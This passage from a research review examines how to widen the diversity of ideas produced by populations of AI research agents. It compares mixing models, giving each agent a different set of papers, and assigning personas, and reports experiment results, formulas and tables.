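The comparison also lacks the baseline that mattered most in the pooling experiment, the best single model. Donaghy and Rastogi give only one coverage figure for all the same-model runs together. If one of the four models filled far more cells than the others, some of the mixed condition's lead could come from including that model.

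A test against human-written programs breaks the results down by model. Depending on the model, each node's best program beat or tied 70% to 85% of the human-written programs in the mixed condition, 54% to 83% in the same-model condition, and 65% to 78% in the solo condition. All four models did best in the mixed condition, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only 2.5 points better there than in the same-model condition, with a spread of about 9 points between runs. A weak model's best program may also descend from one that a stronger model sent it.

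Core War is very different from research. A simulator can score a short program automatically, but a research proposal may need days of experiments, and there is no agreed grid of research directions. The result is most relevant to research where agents improve code against a fixed score.

### Model mixtures in other program-search systems

Other systems of this kind also mix models, but mostly to divide the work between them. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes three such systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the open-source OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, in which fast, cheap models test many candidates and larger ones occasionally contribute a better structural change. AlphaEvolve pairs a small and a large model from the same family, which may add little outside variation.

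Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, let results decide which model to call next. After a model alters a program, the system credits the model with:

credit = exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1

Here r is the new program's score, and b is the higher of its parent's score and the score of the program that started the search. A change that makes the program worse or does nothing earns zero credit. Doubling an improvement more than doubles the credit, so the formula favors models that make risky changes. The system then calls the models with the most credit more often, while still trying those it has used little.

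Allocating calls to models according to how much they improve the score is sensible, but it isn't designed to maintain variety. If one model keeps producing the largest improvements, it will receive most of the calls, and the search will move back towards a single prior. A population meant to cover many directions would need to guarantee each model a minimum share of the calls, or give credit for filling empty cells as well as for improving the score.

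Lange and colleagues compared this adaptive mixture with a fixed mixture and with GPT-5-nano alone on circle packing, the task of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They describe the adaptive mixture as significantly better in the text, but report only a slight improvement over the fixed one in the figure caption. The comparison with GPT-5-nano is weak evidence about the effect of variety, because a mixture that contains stronger models could beat a small model just because those models are stronger.

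A later result on the same problem shows that a good score doesn't require a mixture. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a single open-weight model with eight billion parameters and stored up to 10,000 earlier programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve. Its best sum of radii was 2.63598308, against 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve, which used six leading models, and 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve. ThetaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve is smaller than the error the scoring program allows, so they are effectively tied, but its lead over AlphaEvolve remains after correcting for that error.

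But ThetaEvolve had a much larger budget, generating 512 programs at every step, while ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 in total. A large memory and many attempts can apparently make up for using only one model, at least when the goal is one best solution. Circle packing doesn't test whether this also holds when the goal is to cover many directions.

### Mixed judges and shared gaps

The case for mixing models is weaker when they are used to judge ideas. *MOOSE-Chem2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a rough chemistry hypothesis into a detailed one. GPT-4o-mini proposes one change at a time, and a committee of three models decides whether the new version is better. The paper tests a mixed committee (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-flash and Claude-3-haiku), a committee of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, and one of three copies of Gemini-1.5-flash.

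The mixed committee produced worse hypotheses than the three copies of GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini judged the final hypotheses, those from the mixed committee won 29% of the comparisons and lost 38%, with the rest tied. When Gemini-1.5-flash judged them, they won 8% and lost 27%. The mixed committee did slightly better than the three copies of Gemini-1.5-flash.

This tested only scoring, because GPT-4o-mini proposed every change in all three versions. GPT-4o-mini also combined the three judges' opinions into each decision, which may have helped the committee made of its own copies. The result still makes sense, because a weaker judge can wrongly discard a good idea or keep a bad one, while an unusual proposal from a weaker model uses only one trial and may turn out well. An operator could reasonably use several models to propose ideas and the strongest one to judge them.

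Mixing models also can't do much about gaps that all of them share. Bao and colleagues counted how often hypotheses claimed no effect, no difference or no relationship, for example that a treatment does not change survival. Human scientists don't propose such hypotheses often, but all 26 models, including two research agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

Pooling models averages their habits, so if every model proposes no-effect hypotheses less often than people do, any mixture of them will too. Pooling could still improve coverage in the strict sense, because a large enough pool would contain some of these hypotheses. Similarly, no mixture of the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested could bring the share of ideas motivated by connecting two bodies of work below 47%, compared with 12% for humans.

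Bao and colleagues trace the missing hypotheses to the scientific literature. Researchers often leave studies that found no effect unpublished, so models have few of them to learn from, and a second model trained on the same literature has the same gap. A mixed search might do better than a pool if its score rewarded no-effect hypotheses, but these experiments didn't test that. The human figure comes from finished papers, and researchers may have adjusted their hypotheses after seeing the results, so it may not match what scientists propose before they start.

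## Giving agents different papers to read

Mixing models changes the prior, but every model has learned from much the same literature. An operator can instead keep one model and vary what each agent reads before it proposes ideas. For each agent, the operator draws a new small set of papers and puts their titles and abstracts into the prompt. Every agent gets the same question and instructions, and the operator pools the ideas at the end.

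The operator can choose the papers in several ways. A random draw gives every paper in a collection the same chance of being picked. A relevance-ranked draw picks the papers whose embeddings are most similar to the topic's. A citation-based draw picks highly cited papers, or starts from one paper and follows its references. The operator can also let the agent find papers by writing its own search queries.

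Ranked draws still need some randomness, because otherwise every agent would read the same top eight papers. The usual solution is to draw at random from a longer list. Two random sets of eight papers from a list of 100 share 0.64 papers on average (8 × 8 / 100), while two sets from a list of 20 share 3.2.

### A test on machine-learning topics

Wang and colleagues provided the earlier example of papers that narrowed each agent's ideas but widened the pool. Their experiment covered 15 machine-learning topics, such as reinforcement learning and interpretability. For each topic, they took the 2,000 most relevant papers posted between January and July 2026, then compared five ways of picking eight of them:

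| Strategy | How it picks eight papers |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Random draw from the 100 papers most similar to the topic |
| Citations | Random draw from the 100 most cited of the topic's 2,000 papers |
| Combined | Random draw from a list built from similarity, shared scientific terms and shared citations |
| Core paper | One relevant paper and up to seven of its references |
| Chain | Two relevant papers, each extended through citations into a chain of up to four |

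Each strategy produced ten sets per topic, and each model wrote five ideas from every set. As a baseline, each model also wrote 50 ideas from the topic alone. Ten open-weight models produced 45,000 ideas in total. The main comparison uses four models from 2025, whose training data could not have included the 2026 papers.

Diversity within each set fell by 5.6% to 17.9% across all five strategies. The pooled sets were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than the baseline under the first four strategies, but 0.8% less diverse under the fifth, the chain strategy, which is practically no change.

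The papers affected both the problems the ideas addressed and the methods they used. With core-paper sets, the average distance between the ideas' motivations was 0.274 within a set and 0.369 across the pool.

The citation strategy gave the most diverse ideas in ten of the 15 topics. The 100 papers most similar to a topic probably cluster around its center, while the 100 most cited can come from anywhere among the 2,000, which may explain the result. Popular papers needn't make a population's ideas less diverse if each agent gets a different handful of them.

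The average quality of the ideas hardly changed. A model rated them from 1 to 10, and the average scores for the strategies ranged from 5.72 to 5.91, compared with 5.83 without papers. Ideas based on papers scored slightly higher for significance and lower for feasibility. These differences are hard to interpret, because the model's quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.307 with those of three PhD students on a sample of 20 ideas.

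The effects also differed greatly between topics, which the averages don't show. All five strategies raised diversity and lowered quality in reinforcement learning, but lowered diversity and raised quality in applications to science and cognition.

Some of the pooled gain may come from differences in vocabulary, as with any seed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between embeddings may not reflect real differences in questions or methods.

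### Why sets that are further apart help more

The chain strategy probably failed because its ten sets of papers were too similar to each other. Wang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the papers in each set to find its center, then measured the distances between centers. The average distance was 0.046 for the chain strategy and between 0.066 and 0.115 for the other strategies.

The strategy's design explains this. It starts from the 50 most relevant papers, favors the more relevant of these, and fills any empty places with the most relevant papers left over. Each step pulls the sets towards the middle of the topic.

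The same pattern held within strategies. After adjusting for topic and strategy, the distance between sets correlated with pooled diversity at 0.503, accounting for about a quarter of the remaining variation. This is only an association, but the entropy decomposition introduced earlier gives a reason to expect it. Reading any set of papers tends to lower within-seed diversity, so pooled diversity rises only if varying the set adds more than that loss, and nearly identical sets add little.

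The earlier example treated seeds as either identical or completely different. The version of the decomposition that Jalali and colleagues use also allows for partly similar prompts. Suppose there are n sets and every pair has similarity s. The entropy formula then uses these values in place of probabilities:

(1 + (n − 1)s) / n, once, and (1 − s) / n, n − 1 times

Ten unrelated sets (s = 0) count as ten seeds, and ten identical sets (s = 1) count as one. If similarity is one minus the distance between centers, ten sets at a distance of 0.046 count as about 1.3 seeds, and ten at 0.115 count as about 1.8. The exact values depend on the embedding model, and averaging eight papers makes any two sets look alike, but the figures illustrate how ten different reading lists can count as little more than one.

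### Results with newer models

Wang and colleagues also compared the four 2025 models with their 2026 successors, using the same topics and papers. Averaged over all five strategies, papers raised the diversity of ideas by 0.015 in the older models and lowered it by 0.015 in the newer ones. The effect reversed mainly because the newer models' ideas without papers were 0.027 more diverse, while the diversity of ideas based on papers changed little.

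The effect on quality instead rose, from −0.169 to +0.081. The newer models' ideas scored lower than their predecessors' both with and without papers, but the drop was 0.094 with papers and 0.343 without them. For the newer models, papers seem more useful for maintaining the quality of ideas than for increasing their variety.

It is too early to conclude that different papers no longer help. The diversity effect fell mostly in two of the four model families, Qwen and GLM, and barely changed for Nemotron. The +0.015 for 2025 is also smaller than expected from the pooled gains in the main comparison, so the researchers may have used a different average here. The size of the fall is therefore more informative than the change of sign.

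Three small closed models still benefited in a separate test. These are their pooled diversity scores:

| Strategy | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | 0.273 | 0.314 | 0.347 |
| Relevance | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.364 |
| Citations | 0.339 | 0.398 | 0.378 |
| Combined | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.281 |
| Core paper | 0.342 | 0.391 | 0.371 |
| Chain | 0.308 | 0.359 | 0.332 |

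The relevance, citation and core-paper strategies raised diversity for all three models, by as much as 27% for Gemini, but the combined strategy lowered it for all three. The combined strategy's pooled scores are almost identical to its within-set scores, which is what we would expect if every agent had read the same papers. Since this strategy worked well with the 2025 models, an error in the test seems more likely than a real effect.

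These scores also suggest that giving every agent its own set of papers would raise the pooled score slightly, and that asking for more ideas per set would lower it. With GPT-5.6 Luna and core-paper sets, ideas from the same set were 0.215 apart on average. Only 100 of the 1,225 pairs in a pool of 50 ideas come from the same set, so the pooled score of 0.342 implies that ideas from different sets were about 0.353 apart.

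The models still needed different papers when they could reason before answering. With reasoning on, the 2026 open-weight models' ideas were 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse within a set when the models were given papers than when they weren't. Across sets, papers made the ideas 2.5% to 5.9% more diverse under every strategy except the chain, which lowered diversity by 6.6%.

### Which papers an idea depends on

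An agent given eight papers may not use all of them. To estimate each paper's influence, Wang and colleagues kept the text of a finished idea fixed, removed one paper from the prompt, and had the model predict the same text again. If the predictions barely change, the paper probably had little influence on the idea.

They measured the change at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written in terms of entropy. P is the model's prediction for the next token with all eight papers, and Q is its prediction with one paper missing:

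JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Suppose the model, given all the papers, assigns "graph" a probability of 0.8 and "tree" 0.2, and removing one paper swaps these probabilities. The average of the two predictions is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the divergence is 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if removing the paper didn't change the prediction.

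Each idea has four main parts: a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a validation plan. The influence of paper k on part c is the average divergence over the tokens in that part:

A(k, c) = (1 / |T_c|) × Σ JS(P_j, Q_j), over all tokens j in T_c

Here T_c is the set of tokens in part c, and |T_c| is the number of tokens in that set. Each paper's share is its A(k, c) divided by the total for all eight papers, and the paper with the largest share leads that part.

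In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers led all four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper did. For example, Gemma 4 proposed a way to block harmful text in continuous diffusion language models. A paper on such models led the motivation and the validation plan, and a paper on blocking harmful behavior led the core idea and the approach. The second paper also led the core idea in three of the four other ideas written from the same set of papers.

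This repetition helps explain why ideas from one set are so similar. For each part, 38.7% to 43.2% of pairs of ideas from the same set had the same leading paper, compared with 12.5% if each idea's leading paper were chosen at random from the eight. Groups of ideas that depended on more varied papers were also more diverse (r = 0.70).

That correlation doesn't show that getting a model to use more of its papers would make its ideas more varied, because ideas that differ for any reason will tend to depend on different papers. In one test, when the researchers asked models to name their sources while writing, the average number of leading papers per idea rose from 1.75 to 2.01, but ideas from the same set became 10% closer together. Neither change was statistically significant.

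The order of the papers also strongly affected how much influence each one had. Even when the researchers shuffled the eight papers, whichever came first received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model. The next most influential position received 12.5% to 16.4%. The relevance and citation strategies list papers in rank order, so they put the most typical or most cited paper in the most influential position. Shuffling each list would be an easy way to avoid this, although Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it makes a pool more diverse.

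These scores measure influence on the model's predictions, which isn't quite the same as the scientific origin of an idea. Their correlation with human judgments of each paper's contribution was 0.454. The correlation between different people's judgments was lower, at 0.360.

### How far ideas move from their papers

If agents' ideas stay close to the papers they start from, a population can cover only the areas around its reading lists. Tang and Yang measured this closeness in their twelve-field comparison, in which every agent started from five papers. The average distance between an idea and the center of its five papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

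Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself. A human paper could qualify by citing one of the five in passing, while the agents had all five as their starting point. The results by agent framework are more revealing:

| Source of the ideas | Distance from starting papers | Breadth of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.265 | 0.546 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.313 | 0.570 |
| AI Scientist | 0.320 | 0.548 |
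| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 0.563 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 0.541 |
| Human papers | 0.410 | 0.599 |

All the frameworks except the single prompt let agents search for more papers, and all of these produced ideas further from the starting set than the single prompt did. But Agent Laboratory, whose ideas moved furthest, had the narrowest pool of ideas, so agents can move away from their starting papers and still produce ideas similar to one another. Agent Laboratory's instructions may contribute to this similarity, because they call for a plan that names the machine-learning models to use, even when the topic is forestry or pancreatic cancer.

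Staying close to the papers can therefore help a population. It makes papers an effective seed, because agents that stay close to different papers stay far from one another. But the operator has to provide a broad range of papers, because the agents add little breadth of their own.

Giving agents different papers also changes the topic of their ideas more than the kind of idea they propose. Chen and colleagues found that models too often propose connecting two bodies of work. They reduced each idea to one sentence and looked at its main verb. Although the starting papers were different every time, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from two models, compared with 2.35% of the human ideas. "Replace" appeared in 0.92% of the models' ideas and 9.13% of the human ideas.

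Giving the two models more detail about the papers didn't help. When they read the full papers and worked from their own summaries instead of the abstracts, their mix of ideas moved slightly further from the human one.

### Papers that agents find themselves

Letting each agent search for its own papers saves the operator work, but the seed then depends on the shared prior again. That can bias the selection toward highly cited papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citations from 1,746 language-processing papers and asked six models to fill the gaps from memory. The models chose papers that were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the papers originally cited, and they also favored older work. Some of the difference may come from the matching process, which dropped invented or garbled references and so may have disproportionately removed obscure papers.

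Compared with human authors, the same models cited people further from the writer's own circle of collaborators. That could broaden the sources of any one paper, but not those of the whole population if every agent cited the same well-known work.

Agents that search also don't seem especially good at finding useful papers. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 lead authors which earlier papers had inspired their recent computer-science projects, or could have. They then gave search systems the original research questions and a collection of 191,000 papers. The best embedding search placed 48% of the inspiring papers in its top 20 results. Agents that could search repeatedly, running on GPT-4.1 and o3, placed 42%. An agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 placed 51%, although that model may have seen the finished papers in training.

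The inspiring papers were no more similar to the research question than related papers that the authors had rejected. Ranking papers by similarity therefore doesn't separate the inspiring papers from the related ones, which weakens the case for giving agents only the most relevant papers. The rejected papers had also been cited in the project or ranked highly by a search, so the result doesn't show that any paper would do.

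### Random and off-topic papers

Wang and colleagues drew almost all their papers from the 2,000 most relevant to each topic, so their results provide little evidence about less relevant papers. Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, came closer to testing these. They asked GPT-5 to invent a method for each of 30 machine-learning problems, with the help of 21 short summaries of existing methods. In one condition, they drew the summaries at random from a library covering 446 papers in seven areas of machine learning, so a robotics problem might come with methods from speech recognition.

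Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which of two methods was more novel. The random summaries won 16 of 30 comparisons against summaries from a targeted search across all seven areas, which is no better than chance. The targeted search won 18 to 12 against no summaries and 20 to 9 against summaries from the problem's own area, but neither was statistically significant.

Choi and Song didn't compare random summaries directly with the other two conditions. They did rate every method separately on a five-point scale:

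| Summaries provided | Novelty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 3.63 |
| Same area | 4.07 | 3.47 |
| Targeted search across areas | 4.13 | 3.33 |
| Random | 4.13 | 3.33 |

Summaries of more distant papers were associated with slightly more novelty and slightly less coherence. GPT-5 also used the random summaries less consistently. For eight of the 30 problems, it credited at least one random summary that had no real part in the method, compared with one problem under the targeted search. A seed that an agent ignores adds nothing to the pool, so this could become a bigger problem as the papers get less relevant.

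The experiment is small, and it measured the novelty of single methods rather than the diversity of a pool. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) reports diversity, but it tested random research elements instead of whole papers. Random elements gave the most diverse set of idea titles, while combinations of currently popular elements gave titles closer to those of real conference papers. The paper measured relevance by word overlap with conference titles, so the random ideas may have scored lower only because they were unfashionable.

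Even the randomly drawn papers in Choi and Song's experiment were about machine learning. A test of off-topic papers would give interpretability agents papers on a subject like soil chemistry and measure the diversity of the whole pool. Such papers would make the seeds as different as possible, but the agents might ignore them and return to their usual ideas, or force a connection that nobody would want to pursue. Until someone runs that test, random draws from a long list of papers within the field have better support.

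## Assigning personas

A persona is a shorter seed than a set of papers, usually one sentence in the prompt that asks the model to answer as a particular person, such as a dairy farmer or a retired accountant. Naming the farmer makes farming terms and problems more likely, so the model samples from a different region of its prior, but it adds no knowledge.

If this explanation is right, the persona's talent shouldn't matter. As Deng and colleagues argue, asking a model to be Elon Musk doesn't give it Musk's abilities, and the name helps only if it leads to ideas that other agents don't reach. A list of famous founders could even be a poor choice, because people often write about them together and their names may all lead to similar ideas.

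### Knowledge partitioning and fixation

Deng and colleagues explain the diversity of a group's ideas with two mechanisms. One, which they call knowledge partitioning, is the division of knowledge described earlier, which exists among people but not among copies of a model. It makes the members of a group start from different places.

Fixation is the tendency of later ideas in a session to resemble earlier ones. Product developers who see examples of existing products come up with fewer and less novel ideas. Something similar happens in a language model, because each piece of text it writes depends on the text before it. If the first fitness product on a list is a device that tracks progress, the next few will probably have sensors and tracking too.

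Personas should help with partitioning and make fixation worse. Different personas give sessions different starting points, but each one stays in the prompt and keeps pulling ideas towards one person's concerns. In the entropy formula introduced earlier, personas should increase the differences between seeds and lower the diversity within each seed.

The researchers measured the two mechanisms separately. For partitioning, they compared only the first idea from each session, before fixation could have any effect. For fixation, they counted how many different categories each session had used after each idea, up to the tenth, and fitted a straight line to the counts. The slope is roughly the number of new categories that each further idea adds, so a lower slope means more fixation. It can't exceed 3, because every idea has one category on each of three dimensions.

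### Ordinary people and famous founders

Their first study added two persona conditions to the comparison of people and GPT-4o on fitness products described earlier. Each condition had 99 GPT-4o sessions. In one condition, each session used the persona of a different fitness entrepreneur, such as the founder of Lululemon, from a list the researchers compiled with ChatGPT. In the other, each session used an ordinary persona drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000. These included an award-winning ink chemist and a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, and few had any connection to fitness.

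The ordinary personas produced 208 different combinations of categories, as many as the people did. The entrepreneur personas produced 164, and the sessions without personas produced 89.

Much of this gain came from more varied first ideas. In random groups of ten sessions, the first ideas covered an average of 8.7 categories without personas, 12.3 with entrepreneur personas and 14.1 with ordinary personas, compared with 14.3 for people.

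Ordinary personas also increased fixation, as the researchers had predicted. Without a persona, GPT-4o added categories at the same rate as people, about 1.02 per idea. The rate fell to 0.88 with ordinary personas, while the rate with entrepreneur personas, 0.99, was not significantly different from the rate without personas. GPT-4o explored less in a session with an ordinary persona than in one without, yet the pool of all 99 sessions contained more than twice as many combinations.

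### Drafting short titles first

The second study tried to reduce fixation with a draft-and-revise prompt, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The model first lists ten short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then writes a sentence describing each idea. Because the titles are short, there is less text to pull later ideas in one direction.

The researchers compared 83 sessions per condition to match the number of people who completed a similar exercise. Draft-and-revise raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152 without personas and from 190 to 240 with ordinary personas. The latter total is 22% more than the 196 combinations that people produced in the first study. With personas, the number of new categories per idea rose from 0.88 to 1.07.

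Drafting ten summaries and then revising them didn't help people. Those who did this produced 184 combinations, slightly fewer than those who entered one idea after another, and they came up with new categories at almost the same rate.

However, the gain for models may not come from the revision. In the first study the model gave one idea at a time, while the draft-and-revise prompt asked for all ten in one response, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of revising from the effect of asking for all the ideas together. In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o revise ten complete ideas that it had already written one at a time. With personas, the number of combinations rose only from 190 to 203, and in groups of ten sessions it stayed at about 57.

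This suggests that most of the benefit comes from listing short titles together before developing any of them. A prompt that asked for ten ideas at once without revision would have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

### Results with newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both studies with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same prompts and personas. The table shows the number of combinations from 99 sessions. The human figure is 208.

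| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Draft-and-revise, no persona | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Entrepreneurs | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas with draft-and-revise | 264 | 274 | 263 |

The newer models were less diverse than GPT-4o without help, but the combined technique still raised their diversity well above the human figure. GPT-5.6 Sol had an especially severe partitioning problem. The first ideas from ten of its sessions together used only 4.2 categories on average. A single idea uses three, so the ten sessions must have started with nearly the same product. Ordinary personas raised the average to 13.1 categories.

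The advantage of ordinary personas over entrepreneurs shrank. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the two kinds of persona produced equally diverse first ideas and the same amount of fixation. Deng and colleagues speculate that newer models follow persona instructions more closely, so a founder's name now leads to that founder's particular business.

Personas also seem to work better in larger populations. In groups of ten sessions, ordinary personas on Gemini 3.1 Pro used 51 combinations and people used 59. With all 99 sessions, the personas used slightly more than people, 215 to 208. We would expect this if each persona session is narrow but few of them overlap.

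Whether the combined technique exceeds human diversity depends on the measure. When the researchers also scored each idea by its distance from the average embedding of all the others, people stayed ahead, scoring 11.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11.3 and 10.1 for both GPT models. Differences in wording may inflate the human score, as Deng and colleagues argue, but it is safer to conclude that the technique produces ideas about as diverse as people's than more diverse ones. The researchers didn't test how personas affect the ideas' novelty, feasibility or usefulness.

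### Choosing a set of personas

Drawing personas at random is simple, but a deliberately chosen set might do better. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to choose such a set. Both start by converting every persona description in a pool into an embedding.

A space-filling set represents the pool. A persona in the pool counts as represented if it lies within a distance r of at least one chosen persona, and the method chooses the set that represents as many as possible:

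represented(S) = share of the pool within distance r of some persona in S

A frontier-seeking set spreads its members out. The method looks at the two chosen personas that are closest together and makes the distance between them as large as it can:

separation(S) = min d(p, q), over all pairs p, q in S

Moon and colleagues applied each principle to a fixed pool of personas and to one that a language model had enlarged. For the space-filling version, they divided the embedding space into cells and generated personas until the personas covered nearly all the cells. For the frontier version, they had the model rewrite personas repeatedly and kept those with few close neighbours.

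| Persona set | Share of pool represented | Smallest distance between two personas |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.9% | 13.67 |
| Space-filling, from the fixed pool | 90.1% | 10.52 |
| Frontier-seeking, from the fixed pool | 0.5% | 20.98 |
| Space-filling, from the enlarged pool | 90.5% | 7.91 |
| Frontier-seeking, from the enlarged pool | 0.2% | 24.42 |

Choosing personas that represent a pool can conflict with choosing personas that are as far apart as possible. Suppose a pool contains 95 office workers with slightly different jobs, plus a shepherd, a monk, a deep-sea diver, a lighthouse keeper and a circus performer. Five personas chosen to represent 90% of the pool will all be office workers, while picking the five that are furthest apart will probably select the five who aren't office workers and make up only 5% of the pool.

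The frontier-seeking sets gave more varied answers in all twelve matched comparisons, each of which changed only the principle. The researchers used the open-weight model Gemma 4 and ran six comparisons on each of two tasks, finding unusual uses for everyday objects and answering open-ended user queries from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection. They therefore concluded that the set that best represents a population need not give the widest range of ideas.

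The relationship was weaker across all 14 configurations they tried. The distance between personas correlated with the spread of answers at 0.40 for unusual uses (90% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 for user queries.

The benefit also varied by task. For user queries, the effective number of different answers was 1.39 without personas, 2.17 with random ones and 2.81 with the generated frontier set, so random personas provided over half of the gain. Random personas helped much less with unusual uses, where the number of distinct categories per valid use was 0.29 without personas, 0.33 with random ones and 0.43 with the frontier set. They made no difference on a third task, which was to list ten nouns as unrelated as possible.

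The frontier personas lowered the rated usefulness of the unusual uses by 5%, and 98.5% of the answers remained valid. A prompt written to encourage creative answers, without personas, widened the spread of ideas much more than the personas did. It scored about 5.2 on a measure of this spread, compared with 1.4 for the plain prompt and 2.5 for the frontier personas. Combining the creative prompt with the personas raised the score to 6.1 but lowered usefulness to 3.4, compared with 4.3 for the plain prompt.

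### A mixture of 32 personalities

Personas can also differ in personality alone. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, set each of five personality traits to high or low, which makes 32 profiles. They asked three models for short stories, slogans for a new smartphone and unusual uses for common objects, with one answer per request.

Their score divides the models' diversity by that of people doing the same task without AI. With the embedding measure they used, it reduces to a ratio of average pairwise distances:

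ρ = (average distance between model answers) / (average distance between human answers)

A score of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. The table shows the scores without personas, then with the mixture of 32.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.66 → 0.93 |
| Stories | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.45 → 0.72 |
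| Unusual uses | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.65 → 0.77 |

Eight of the nine combinations improved. The exception was GPT-5.4 on unusual uses, where the change could be due to chance. No score reached 1, although the confidence interval for Claude's slogans included 1.

Some of this gain may come from a change of voice. The model was told to let the personality affect tone and style as well as creative choices, and an embedding reflects both. The problem probably matters most for slogans of up to six words, where GPT-5.4 improved most. In a separate analysis of the answers without personas, Azad and Baten grouped unusual uses by their underlying concept, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.87, compared with 0.53 using embeddings. The embedding score had therefore understated the variety of its concepts. A similar analysis of the persona answers would show how much of their gain comes from more varied concepts.

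### When personas reduced diversity

The clearest contrary evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Boussioux and colleagues on business ideas for a circular economy, in which companies reuse and recycle materials. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reanalysed 54 human ideas and 30 GPT-4 ideas per condition and found that random personas made the GPT-4 ideas more alike.

Random personas raised average similarity from 0.465 without a persona to 0.56 for problems, and from 0.562 to 0.62 for solutions. When GPT-4 generated ideas by a second method, random personas raised similarity from 0.582 to 0.642 for problems and from 0.596 to 0.678 for solutions. A different measure, similarity to the average of the other ideas, also rose in all four cases. Expert personas made little difference, changing average similarity by at most 0.022 in either direction. The human ideas were far more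 varied, with similarities of 0.254 for problems and 0.382 for solutions.

Each number is uncertain because there were only 30 ideas per condition, and the reanalysis tested each condition against the human ideas, not against the condition without personas. Still, noise alone probably doesn't explain why all four changes were increases.

The same paper found the opposite in its own experiment on products for college students. GPT-4o ran in 20 sessions, each with a different student persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Diversity rose from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the 0.773 for humans.

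The researchers then varied how eccentric the personas were. The last column shows how much more similar the ideas were to each other, on average, than human ideas were, so lower numbers mean more diversity.

| Personas | Examples | Similarity above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | First-year business students | 0.088 |
| Wealthy professionals | Venture capitalist, hedge fund manager | 0.048 |
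| Varied students | Jazz-playing music major, veteran in a wheelchair | 0.029 |
| Unusual people | Falconer, yo-yo champion | 0.037 |
| Outlandish characters | Mars colonist, sentient cloud | 0.055 |

Diversity was highest with the varied students and significantly lower with the outlandish characters. On a map of the embeddings, eccentric personas moved the ideas away from human ideas, but they still formed clusters.

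This is compatible with the success of frontier-seeking sets if the distance between personas matters more than their distance from ordinary people. A Mars colonist and a time traveller are both far from a typical student, but they may both lead to science-fiction gadgets. Moon and colleagues chose personas that were far from one another, and a list of eccentric personas doesn't guarantee that distance.

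### What might explain the difference

Personas helped with student products and hurt with circular-economy ideas. The measure can't explain this difference, because the paper used average pairwise similarity for both. The number of ideas can't explain it either, because a smaller sample makes average similarity noisier but doesn't bias it upward.

A more plausible cause is how the personas were chosen. The reanalysis describes the Boussioux personas only as random or expert. If they were similar, or if several ideas came from the same persona, they could have added fixation without much partitioning. The eccentricity test partly supports this, since nearly identical student personas gave a diversity of about 0.69, barely above the 0.68 without personas. Similar personas can therefore remove the benefit, but in that test they did not lower diversity below the no-persona level, so something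 else probably contributed to the Boussioux result.

The effect of personas may depend partly on the task. A persona suggests who would use a product and what that person needs, which helps a model invent fitness equipment or dorm accessories. A random persona may help less when the task is to find a way to reuse industrial materials, and the model may fall back on its usual ideas and add similar details to each. Personas also had no effect on lists of unrelated nouns, which suggests that the task matters, although *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* didn't test this explanation.

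Boussioux and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4, while the positive results come from GPT-4o and later models. Running the circular-economy task on a current model, with personas from the public collection that Deng and colleagues used, would help tell these explanations apart.

### Personas for research agents

None of these four papers tested personas on research ideas. Deng and colleagues list hypothesis generation and scientific discovery among their questions for future work. Azad and Baten note that scientific hypotheses would need their own human baseline and measure of similarity.

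The results for products may not carry over to research. A dairy farmer's needs can inspire a product, but they have little to do with most questions in machine learning. Personas with different research training, such as a statistician and a field ecologist, might do more to change an agent's choice of method. But they might change only its vocabulary, and a set of experts could be as similar to one another as a list of famous founders.

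Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of personas by the spread of the first ideas it produces rather than by how detailed or realistic each persona is. For research agents, that would mean collecting one short proposal per persona and counting the distinct directions, which an operator can do with little compute before a long run.

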